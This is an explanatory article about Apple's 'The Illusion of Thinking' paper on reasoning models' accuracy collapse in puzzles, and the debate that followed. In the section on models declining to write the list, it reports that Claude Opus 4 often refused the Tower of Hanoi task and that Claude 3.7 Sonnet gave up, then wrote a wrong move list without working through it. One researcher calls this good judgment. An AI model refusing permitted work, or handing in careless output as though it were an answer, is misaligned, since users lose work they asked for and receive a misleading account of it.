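# Parshin Shojaee's "The Illusion of Thinking" and the debate over whether reasoning models generalize

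## Reasoning models and the Apple experiments of June 2025

Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025. They gave AI models four kinds of puzzle and reported that, as the puzzles grew larger, even models trained to reason step by step went from solving most instances to solving none. The result became evidence in the debate over whether such models reason generally or reproduce patterns from their training text. The researchers revised the paper in November 2025, and NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, published it that year.

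### How reasoning models work

A language model writes text one token (a short word or part of one) at a time. A standard model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes a long chain of steps, called a reasoning trace, in which it may try an approach, check it and switch to another. The technique began with prompting. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), researchers noticed in 2022 that standard models made fewer mistakes on simple logic and mathematics problems when a user showed them worked examples or told them to think step by step. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, work step by step without being prompted to.

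Developers produce this behaviour through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as contest questions whose answers are whole numbers. The model attempts each problem many times, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then adjusts the model to make text like that in the successful attempts more likely. Over many problems, habits such as checking a result become more common because they lead to more correct answers. In the basic version of the method, the program grades only the final answer, not the steps.

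Long traces use more test-time compute, the computation used while a model answers a question rather than during training. It is harder to settle whether this extra computation produces general reasoning. A model generalizes when it succeeds on problems that differ from those in training, including larger versions of familiar ones. If it has learned a puzzle's procedure, it should be able to solve larger versions, and it should do about as well on an obscure puzzle as on a famous one of similar difficulty. If it is pattern matching, or producing text that resembles solutions in its training data, it should do better on familiar puzzles. A model may also do some of both. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models sit "somewhere in the middle", nearer to pattern matching. Failure on large puzzles alone cannot show which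 a model is doing, because a solver with the right procedure and an occasional slip would also fail on long ones.

### Shojaee's earlier work

Shojaee worked on the paper during an internship at Apple, while she was a doctoral student in computer science at Virginia Tech. She and Mirzadeh, an Apple researcher, contributed equally. Shojaee writes on her website that she is interested in how language models reason and adapt to new scenarios, and in how these abilities can serve scientific discovery. The authors replied to critics in an appendix to the revised paper. Apple did not make its researchers available for interviews when Quanta Magazine wrote about the dispute in 2026.

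Shojaee had faced the problem of telling recall from reasoning in earlier research. *LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for the equation behind a set of measurements. A language model proposes the form of the equation as a short program with blanks for the constants, an ordinary optimizer fits the constants to the data, and the best programs go back into the prompt as examples for the next round. On a standard test set of 120 physics equations from Richard Feynman's lectures, the system reached a low error in fewer than 20 rounds. Shojaee and her colleagues took this speed as a sign of recitation, since the equations are common in textbooks, and wrote four new problems with unfamiliar terms.

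*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a benchmark of 239 problems. In 111 of them, a known physics equation is rearranged to solve for a different variable. The other 128 combine known terms with invented ones. The best system found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. On the problems with invented terms, no system scored above 28.1% in any of the four scientific fields. The rearranged equations were much harder than the originals even when the two were equally complex, which suggests that the originals were easier because they were familiar. The test used only standard language models, all of them small or old for the time.

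Scores on the invented-term problems have since risen for predicting data but remain low for finding the correct form of the equation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery*, report a system with numerical tools that predicts every held-out measurement to within 1% on 79.1% of the problems, though they also used problems from this benchmark family to develop the tools. An equation can fit the data closely and still have the wrong form. On form, *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) lists no method above 8.8%, using fairly small open models.

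### Why puzzles

At Apple, Shojaee and colleagues began with a similar suspicion about mathematics tests. They compared reasoning models with standard ones, giving both the same total number of tokens. Standard models write shorter answers, so they got more attempts from the same number of tokens. The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The two kinds of model scored about the same on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. Reasoning models had a small lead on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and a larger lead on the 2025 contest.

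The newer problems may have been harder and brought out a real advantage, or the older problems, or close copies of them, may have been in the training data, which is known as contamination. Human contestants scored better in 2025 than in 2024, while the models scored worse, which suggested contamination. That inference is reasonable, but the evidence is weak, because each year's contest has only 30 problems and what is easy for teenagers need not be easy for a language model. "The Illusion of Thinking" claimed only some degree of contamination, and concluded that the research needed tasks whose difficulty could be controlled.

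Puzzles offered that control because an experimenter can make them larger, by adding a disk or a block, without changing the rules. The prompt can state every rule in full, and a program can check each move. Puzzles offer less protection from contamination than they appear to, since solution methods for all four probably appear in the training data, as "The Illusion of Thinking" acknowledges.

| Puzzle | Task | N | Moves needed |
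|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)^2 − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across in a small boat; no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present | Actor–agent pairs | Roughly linear in N; 11 for three pairs |
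| Blocks World | Rearrange two stacks of blocks into one stack in a set order, moving only top blocks | Blocks | Roughly linear in N |

The Tower of Hanoi grows so fast because of its structure. To move N disks, a solver has to shift the N − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then bring the N − 1 back on top of it. If T(N) is the number of moves, then T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1, and since T(1) = 1 this works out at 2^N − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twelve take 4,095. With three disks the solution has seven moves, and the authors included it in the prompt to show the format (disk 1 is the smallest, and each stack reads from bottom to top):

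| Move | Disk | From | To | Left peg | Middle peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Left | Right | 3, 2 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Left | Middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Right | Middle | 3 | 2, 1 | – |
| 4 | 3 | Left | Right | – | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | Middle | Left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | Middle | Right | 1 | – | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | Left | Right | – | – | 3, 2, 1 |

The number of moves required in Checker Jumping grows more slowly. With N checkers of each color, every red checker must pass every blue one, which takes N^2 jumps. The swap also takes 2N slides, so four checkers of each color require 24 moves.

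The main comparison used two matched pairs of models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the standard model DeepSeek-V3. Shojaee and colleagues also tested a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. OpenAI does not show its models' reasoning traces, so for o3-mini the team could only check the answers and count the tokens. The published version adds a pair of open models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. For each puzzle size, the team analysed 25 answers per model, leaving out answers in the wrong format. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

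The models had to write out every move without running code. A simulator then carried out the moves in order, checked each against the rules, and recorded where the first error occurred. To count as correct, an answer had to use only legal moves and end at the goal, but it did not have to be the shortest solution. After critics objected to some of the largest puzzles, the revised paper stopped at 12 disks in Tower of Hanoi and five pairs in River Crossing.

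### Accuracy and effort as the puzzles grow

Shojaee and colleagues found three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on the largest ones both kinds scored zero. This pattern held when both kinds had the same token budget, so extra attempts did not help the standard models solve the large puzzles.

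"The Illusion of Thinking" calls the fall to near zero an accuracy collapse. The collapse point varied between puzzles far more than solution length would suggest. In the Tower of Hanoi, models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves; DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of eight-disk instances before collapsing at nine. In Checker Jumping the collapse came at four checkers a side, which takes 24 moves, and in River Crossing mostly at three pairs, which takes 11. In Blocks World it came at around 30 blocks. With 25 answers per size, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of about one in ten, but the zeros continued at larger sizes and appeared in every model tested, so the collapse is a solid finding for the models of early 2025 under these test conditions.

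The number of tokens in the traces rose with puzzle size at first, but close to the point of collapse it fell even as the puzzles kept growing. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the traces ended well below the token limit, and "The Illusion of Thinking" concludes that the models have "a fundamental scaling limitation" in how they use test-time compute. Calling the limit fundamental is an interpretation, because the results fit both an inability to use more tokens and a habit, learned in training, of cutting short attempts that seldom succeed.

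### Where the move lists went wrong

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested whether the models failed because they could not find a method. The authors added pseudocode for a complete solution to the prompt, for the Tower of Hanoi and, in the revision, for Checker Jumping. Accuracy hardly changed, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They took this as a sign that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as discovering them.

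The Hanoi test supports that reading better than the Checker Jumping test does. The Hanoi pseudocode determines every move, so a model only has to execute it. The Checker Jumping pseudocode is a backtracking search that tries each possible move in turn and backs up when it reaches a dead end. A model following it still has to do the searching, so there is less reason to expect a gain. However, the Hanoi method is so well known that the models may have had little to learn from seeing it again.

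The simulator recorded where each answer first went wrong. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the entire solution for ten, because the ten smallest disks have to reach the third peg first. A program following the procedure would therefore write the same first 1,023 moves in both cases. The model evidently did not apply one procedure in the same way at both sizes, although random slips would also make first errors come at different points, and with 25 answers per size, the difference could be due to chance.

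"The Illusion of Thinking" also compared how far reasoning and standard models got through a puzzle's list of moves before making an error. Reasoning models got further on average, but their results varied more, and at puzzle sizes where both kinds scored zero, a standard model sometimes got further.

The most telling comparison is between Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. The same Claude model that solved the five-disk Hanoi almost every time, in 31 moves, failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, and made its first error as early as the fourth move. River Crossing offers more choices at each step, but Shojaee and colleagues argue that the three-pair puzzle has far fewer possibilities to search than the eight-disk Hanoi, where the model only begins to struggle. They suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seldom seen them in training.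 Failure on unfamiliar puzzles is what one would expect from pattern matching, and it resembles the gap between familiar and rearranged equations in Shojaee's benchmark. This explanation remains a conjecture because they could not inspect the training data, and they also warn against ranking difficulty across puzzles by solution length alone.

### What the reasoning traces contained

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, "The Illusion of Thinking" also examined the reasoning trace, the text the model wrote before its answer. The prompt told the models to write a complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution. A script extracted these lists from each trace and removed duplicates, and the simulator checked them. Shojaee and colleagues recorded how far into the trace each list appeared, whether it was correct, and, if not, where it first went wrong.

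Shojaee and colleagues found that on easy puzzles the model often wrote a correct solution early in its reasoning trace and then went on to write wrong ones, a waste that researchers call overthinking. On medium-sized puzzles, wrong attempts came first and the correct solution came late. Past the point where accuracy collapsed, the traces contained no correct solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, solutions later in the trace began to be more accurate than earlier ones at about five disks, and from eight disks on accuracy was close to zero throughout the trace.

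Two of the traces that the paper reproduces illustrate this. In Tower of Hanoi with two disks, which takes three moves, the model found the answer at once and then repeated it six times, partly because it kept returning to a supposed typo in the question. In River Crossing with two pairs, it rejected legal moves as violations, missed a real violation in its own final plan, and declared the plan correct.

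The method shows when correct solutions appear in the text, but not how the model arrives at them. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that a trace is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed. This caveat does not affect the finding that no correct solution appears in the traces for large puzzles. The authors' description of a model "fixating" on an early mistake is less well supported.

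### The authors' conclusion

In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues conclude that "these models still fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers". They make a narrower claim in the introduction to the published paper, about problem-solving in planning tasks. In the abstract on Apple's website, they say that the results raise "crucial questions" about the models' "true reasoning capabilities". They ask in the introduction whether the models only match patterns, but despite the title, they never claim to have shown this. They also credit reasoning models with a real advantage on medium-sized puzzles. The forecasts about AI that others drew from the paper go further than its text.

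"The Illusion of Thinking" lists three limitations. Its puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and may not represent messier problems or ones that depend on knowledge of the world. The researchers had access to most of the closed models only through the companies' interfaces, so they could not study the models' internals. By using simulators, they also assumed that every step can be checked exactly, which is seldom possible in less structured fields.

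## The objections of June 2025 and the authors' answers

Most people who heard of the Apple paper in June 2025 learned about it from commentators, who claimed more than the authors had. In *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, the blogger thezvi quotes a post on X with 12 million views whose writer said Apple had proved that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all".

### Marcus's reading

In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus gave the paper its best-known interpretation, that the accuracy collapse was an old failure of neural networks appearing in a newer kind of network. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued since 1998 that neural networks can handle new cases only if they resemble the training data, or fall "within the training distribution". His 1998 paper showed early networks failing outside that distribution on simple mathematics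 and sentence prediction. A year later, he reported that seven-month-old infants could extrapolate in a way that the standard networks of the time could not.

Marcus connected this to Kambhampati's arguments that a reasoning trace does not always correspond to what the model does, that people read too much into traces by calling them thinking, and that a correct-looking trace can end in a wrong answer. Marcus concluded that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do whatever people can, "seem truly remote". Kambhampati was milder, telling Marcus that failing to learn any single algorithm reliably was "not a complete deal killer", since a model could still learn to approximate an algorithm over longer and longer stretches.

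The experiments only partly support Marcus's reading. The authors could not see the training data, so they could not measure how far any puzzle lay outside it. Tower of Hanoi is also a poor example of an unfamiliar problem, since Marcus himself remarks that the web is full of code for solving it. Its longer solutions may still be unfamiliar, because a written-out list of 255 moves is presumably much rarer than one of seven.

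### Output limits

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, objected that the larger puzzles need more reasoning than a model has room to write. An X user called Lisan al Galib reran the Tower of Hanoi test with the paper's prompts and counted about ten tokens per move. At that rate the answers have these lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to write the list once | Tokens to write it twice |
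|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 10,220 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 655,340 |

The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, too few for a correct answer with 13 or more disks. Lisan al Galib put the limit for o3-mini at 100,000, which is enough for 13 disks but not 14. The last column matters because the reasoning trace counts towards the limit, and the prompt told models to write a complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution. A model with a 64,000-token limit would therefore also have run out of tokens if it drafted the 12-disk solution once and then copied it into its answer.

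With eight disks, though, the list takes up only 4% of the budget. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, concedes that the authors should have dealt with the limit at the largest sizes, but correctly points out that it cannot explain failures at eight disks. Greenblatt's version of the objection is harder to dismiss because he counts the reasoning as well as the list. But most traces ended well short of the limit and grew shorter near the collapse, so the models were not running out of tokens.

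### Models that decline to write the list

The models may have given up on the longer puzzles. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, also reran the Hanoi test. He reported that from nine disks on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said the task needed too many tokens to do by hand and gave the correct algorithm, then wrote out a wrong list of moves in the requested format without reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4, a newer model, regularly refused to try. "The Illusion of Thinking" had called the shrinking reasoning traces counterintuitive, but Chan, as quoted by The Decoder, saw "evidence of good judgment on the part of the models". He thought the habit came from training, which rewards models for solving mathematics problems and writing working code, but seldom for carrying out hundreds of steps by hand.

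This explains the falling token counts on the Tower of Hanoi better than a "fundamental" limit does. It could also have lowered the scores. Shojaee and colleagues left out answers in the wrong format, so a plain refusal would not have counted as a failure, but the careless lists that Chan saw would have passed the filter and scored zero.

The authors' best evidence against this explanation is where the errors fall. A model that only stops early leaves an incomplete list of legal moves, but the simulator found wrong moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks. Eight disks is below the size at which Chan saw Claude give up. However, Lisan al Galib reported that the same model stopped working through the steps above about seven disks. If the seven-disk figure is right, some of the eight-disk errors may also come from lists the model wrote without working through the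 steps.

The other puzzles are stronger evidence against the objection. Models also failed River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles that take only 11 and 24 moves, too few for length to make a model give up. Colin Fraser, whom thezvi quotes in the paper's defence, summed up the case as "It can't do the steps." Thezvi answered that failing to do something in one test does not show an inability to do it. That reply is fair for ten-disk Hanoi but weak for an 11-move puzzle that the model tried and got wrong.

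### The impossible River Crossing puzzles

The first version of the paper contained a clear mistake. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the authors included such puzzles and scored every answer to them as a failure.

The mistake invalidates those data points but not the finding of a collapse, because the models had already failed at three pairs, where the boat holds two and a solution exists. The six people and the boat in that puzzle, each on one of two banks, can be arranged in at most 128 ways, and the rules forbid many of those. A model with 64,000 tokens could have worked through all of them.

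Chan questioned the paper's suggestion that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are scarce on the web. He easily found solutions for three pairs, including on Wikipedia, under the older names "missionaries and cannibals" and "jealous husbands". He also noticed that models seemed to do much better when he used those names instead of actors and agents, and that they sometimes gave the right answer after a trace that had failed to find it. He took this as a sign of memorised solutions, and called it the best case he could make for the paper. He gave no success rates, so the improvement remains an impression. Still, renaming the passengers should not affect a solver that works from the rules alone, so the apparent difference is more direct evidence of pattern matching than the collapse itself.

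### Random sampling

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The main experiments used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so over a long list of moves an unlucky draw could produce a wrong move even if the model gave the right one the highest probability.

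To test this, Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token. It still collapsed, and did so earlier on two puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. In Blocks World, its accuracy fell to zero at four blocks, whereas with sampling it had scored 44.1% there and did not collapse until 30 blocks.

Unlucky draws are therefore not the main cause, at least for DeepSeek-R1. The test is less informative about where the collapse falls, because at temperature zero a model gives essentially the same answer every time. Its 25 attempts at one puzzle amount to a single attempt, and a model that usually fails will show a flat zero. The authors write that sampling delays the collapse "slightly", but a shift from four blocks to 30 is large. Removing chance also does not make each step correct. Later experiments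 took up the separate question of how small error rates build up over a long list.

### Writing a program instead

The models' critics and defenders all agreed that a good model can write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi at any size. Chan took this as evidence of understanding. He also argued, in a passage that The Decoder reproduces, that people should assess the whole system rather than the language model alone, because products such as ChatGPT already give the model tools, including a way to run code.

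Shojaee and colleagues reply in their appendix with an analogy to an exam. A teacher who asks students to integrate a function by hand knows that software could do it at once, but asks anyway to find out whether they understand integration. Marcus had made almost the same comparison in June. He added that the researchers wanted to see how models explore solutions unaided, and that a model that merely retrieves code from the web will help less with a new problem.

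The analogy fits River Crossing, where a solver has to find something out, better than it fits the Tower of Hanoi. An examiner learns about a student's understanding from one well-chosen integral, and would learn little more from a thousand repetitions of the same step. A student who wrote a correct general method and then made a mistake on line 50 would get most of the marks, but Apple's scoring gives such an answer none.

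Marcus also argued that success with code is a "huge win for neurosymbolic AI", meaning systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Code is symbolic, so in his view a model that needs it confirms the approach he had recommended for years. He is partly right, because the interpreter supplies the exactness that the network lacks. But the network determines that a program is needed and writes it, and a language model that calls an ordinary interpreter is a much looser hybrid than the integrated designs he had in mind. Marcus himself thought the combination was not yet reliable or general.

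### Supplying an algorithm the model knows

Iman Mirzadeh, who led the work with Shojaee, told Marcus that the paper was "not just about 'solving' the puzzle", and pointed out that the models did no better even when the prompt included the solution algorithm. Mirzadeh concluded that the models' process "is not logical and intelligent", a stronger claim than any in the paper.

Chan's simpler explanation was that the models already know the Hanoi algorithm, since they can recite it, so supplying it adds nothing. Chan thought they struggled to execute it by hand hundreds of times. "The Illusion of Thinking" had drawn much the same conclusion about execution, so the disagreement is over whether the result is surprising and what it implies about reasoning.

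In the revision, Shojaee and colleagues added the same test for Checker Jumping, a puzzle whose solution the models are less likely to have memorized. But the pseudocode they supplied, a backtracking search, leaves most of the work to the model and does not define TryMove, the function meant to check whether a move is legal.

A real list of steps for this puzzle would have been easy to write. Because there is only one empty space, each colour has at most one legal move at a time, so a list of whose turn it is determines the whole solution. With four checkers a side, the colours alternate in runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 moves, which add up to the required 24. If the models had failed with that rule in the prompt, the authors would have had a strong result about execution on a less familiar puzzle. As it stands, the Checker Jumping test does little to answer Chan, and the claim depends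 on the Tower of Hanoi.

### Lawsen's joke

Alex Lawsen, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did not mean his rebuttal seriously, but it spread further than any other. He wrote the short comment with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, which he listed as first author. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiments.

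"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" correctly pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. It also claimed that models scored zero on these puzzles for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but it included no model output showing that any model had done so.

The comment's token arithmetic was wrong. Its formula, 5 × (2^N − 1)^2 tokens for N disks, grows with the square of the number of moves because it assumes that a model writes out the full sequence of moves again at every step, which the prompt did not require. By that formula seven disks would take about 80,600 tokens, more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet was allowed, yet the model solved most seven-disk puzzles. In a corrected version, Lawsen used ten tokens a move, which puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks, and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before that limit. The correction removed the comment's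 main argument about the Tower of Hanoi.

In a small experiment, Opus and Lawsen also asked four models to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. They reported "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but said they had run too few trials for firm statistics. Only one of the four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been in Apple's tests. The result is believable, but writing a textbook function shows that a model knows the method, which nobody disputed.

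According to The Decoder, Lawsen later explained that the comment was a joke full of errors and called its spread "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's account of learning that he had misjudged it when a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality, so what he had "intended as obvious satire" looked like ordinary work. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called it an "error-ridden joke" and said the Apple paper's main claim still stood. Greenblatt and Chan had made the better points seriously, so the joke doesn't settle the debate either way.

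### What the revision changed

Apple's researchers conceded the points they could not defend by dropping the largest River Crossing and Tower of Hanoi puzzles in their revision. They had earlier illustrated the models' inconsistency by comparing Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, where a complete answer was impossible, to the same puzzle with eight. They now compare 12 disks with ten. Besides the two new tests, Shojaee and colleagues added a passage explaining why they do not rank difficulty across puzzles.

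Shojaee and colleagues kept the title, the three ranges of difficulty and the suggestion of possible "fundamental barriers". Keeping the title and the three ranges is defensible, because the collapse began at puzzle sizes to which the critics' arithmetic does not apply. The suggestion of "fundamental barriers" is harder to justify after Chan's observation that Claude often chose not to work through the moves.

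### Reasoning and reliability

Chan's broader argument does not depend on any number in the paper being wrong. He granted that language models might never carry out thousands of steps by hand without an error, but denied that this would show an inability to reason. He said he could not write out 1,023 Hanoi moves without an error either, and would write a script instead. He thought critics treat reasoning as all or nothing, so that a system has either a general algorithm or only memory. His counterexample, which The Decoder retells, is a person catching a ball, who uses learned shortcuts rather than solving equations. On this account, generalization comes in degrees, from single remembered cases through rough rules to broader ones, and the useful question is how far a system's rules carry over to problems people care about.

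Marcus had anticipated the comparison with people and called it the real weakness in the paper's argument, since many humans also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He answered that people built computers to do long, tedious calculations without mistakes. He would not entrust infrastructure to a system that sometimes makes basic arithmetic errors, and he thought an AGI worth the name should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability.

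This answer changes the subject from whether a model reasons to whether anyone can depend on it. Chan was willing to let Marcus define AGI that way, but thought the definition left out the kind of intelligence that lets people do research or run a business. But Marcus still has a point about dependability. He wrote that a model that handles six disks but collapses by eight gives "the illusion of mastery". Its user cannot tell in advance at what size, or on which slightly different task, it will start to fail.

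## Later experiments on long step-by-step tasks, July 2025 to 2026

The simplest explanation of the accuracy collapse is that a small chance of error at each move adds up over many moves. Let p be the per-step accuracy, the probability that a model makes a move correctly given that all its earlier moves were correct. If p is the same for every move and one wrong move makes the answer wrong, a solution of T moves is correct with probability p^T.

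### What a constant error rate predicts

Suppose a model solves 80% of seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which take 127 moves. Then p is the 127th root of 0.8, or about 0.998, which means roughly one error in 570 moves. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the success rate:

| Disks | Moves | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 80% |
| 8 | 255 | 64% |
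| 9 | 511 | 41% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 17% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 3% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Under 0.1% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, scored close to zero at eight disks. If it solved seven disks 80% of the time, a constant error rate per move would predict 64% at eight. The conclusion does not depend on the 80%, which is an illustrative figure. Shojaee and colleagues report that models scored above 50% on Hanoi puzzles of around 100 moves. Even 50% at seven disks would predict about 25% at eight, and a model with a true success rate of 25% would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing 25 times in a row.

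The position of the errors supports the same conclusion. The first 127 moves of the shortest eight-disk solution are the seven-disk solution with the middle and right pegs swapped, so Claude should have got past move 127 about as often as it solved seven disks. Yet its first error typically came around move 40 or 50. So p was lower from early on in the larger puzzle, not just towards the end of the longer list, which suggests that the model approached it differently. That fits the reports from June 2025 that Claude stopped working through the moves at about this size.

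By contrast, a constant error rate is enough to explain why DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at nine disks. Its 18.2% success rate at eight disks implies a per-step accuracy of about 0.993. At that accuracy, it would succeed 3% of the time at nine disks, and would therefore score zero out of 25 more than 40% of the time.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), three researchers at the drug company Pfizer, had complained in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that Apple never compared its results with this baseline. They calculated that a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.9999 would complete a 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time. The complaint is fair, but their example does not explain the collapse, because the same model would solve an eight-disk puzzle 97% of the time.

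Compounding slips explain the failures on River Crossing even less well. A model with a constant error rate would have to get almost one move in five wrong to fail nine times out of ten on an 11-move puzzle. Errors that frequent mean the model cannot work out the next move.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Per-step accuracy could fall because a model's own earlier output misleads it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. On each turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers supplied the knowledge and the plan, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

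They ran the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without reasoning traces. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so errors were not accumulating at a constant rate.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' chat histories so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was fully correct, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, an effect of the longer context alone, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But every standard model, regardless of size, made more errors as the share of wrong answers in its history increased.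 Language models learn to produce likely continuations of text, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a history full of mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

Turning on reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 did not fall when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations, and these models do not see their earlier reasoning traces, so they start each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier turns also helped standard models, which supports the second reason.

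Self-conditioning is therefore a good explanation for the standard models' failures in Apple's tests, but a doubtful one for the reasoning models' failures. It could still occur within a single reasoning trace, where the model sees its earlier mistakes. The experiment did not test this because it changed only the answers from previous turns.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn while staying at least 80% accurate. When they had to answer directly, DeepSeek-V3 and other large standard models could not get past six. With reasoning, the results were much higher and varied widely:

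| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column applies the p^T formula to their results. If p is constant, the length a model can manage at a given success rate s is ln(s)/ln(p), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. In the Tower of Hanoi, doubling the length adds one disk. GPT-5's figure would be enough for 11 disks if a Hanoi move were as easy as an addition. A Hanoi move is probably harder, because each move depends on the one before, whereas Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model can add numbers in any order or in groups.

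These results are evidence against a fixed limit on how far models can carry out a procedure, because the limit differed eighteenfold between models released within months of each other. Sinha and colleagues go further and argue that models fail on long tasks because of errors in execution, which people mistake for failures of reasoning. They say the models Apple tested evidently had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves. This argument is persuasive for the Tower of Hanoi but not for River Crossing, where the first error came as early as move four.

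### A million moves without an error

If a long context lowers per-step accuracy, starting a new context for each move should keep accuracy high. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no earlier history. The model replies with one move and the resulting position, which an ordinary program passes to the next call.

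The strategy reduces each move to a small decision. With an even number of disks, for example, a solver can alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along (left to middle, middle to right, right to left) and making the only legal move of another disk. The solver can tell which comes next from the previous move.

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated error rates on a sample of moves. Each model's rate stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, and small standard models did about as well as reasoning models. o3-mini had the lowest error rate of the OpenAI models compared. Its accuracy had collapsed in Apple's experiments, where it had to write the whole solution in one answer.

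A stable error rate is not enough for a million moves, so MAKER also takes votes. It asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors fall on one alternative, the correct move wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p at 0.998, close to the value in the seven-disk example, the formula gives these results:

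| Lead required (k) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of solving 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500 | Effectively zero |
| 2 | 1 in 250,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99% |

Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three and used GPT-4.1-mini, a small standard model. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

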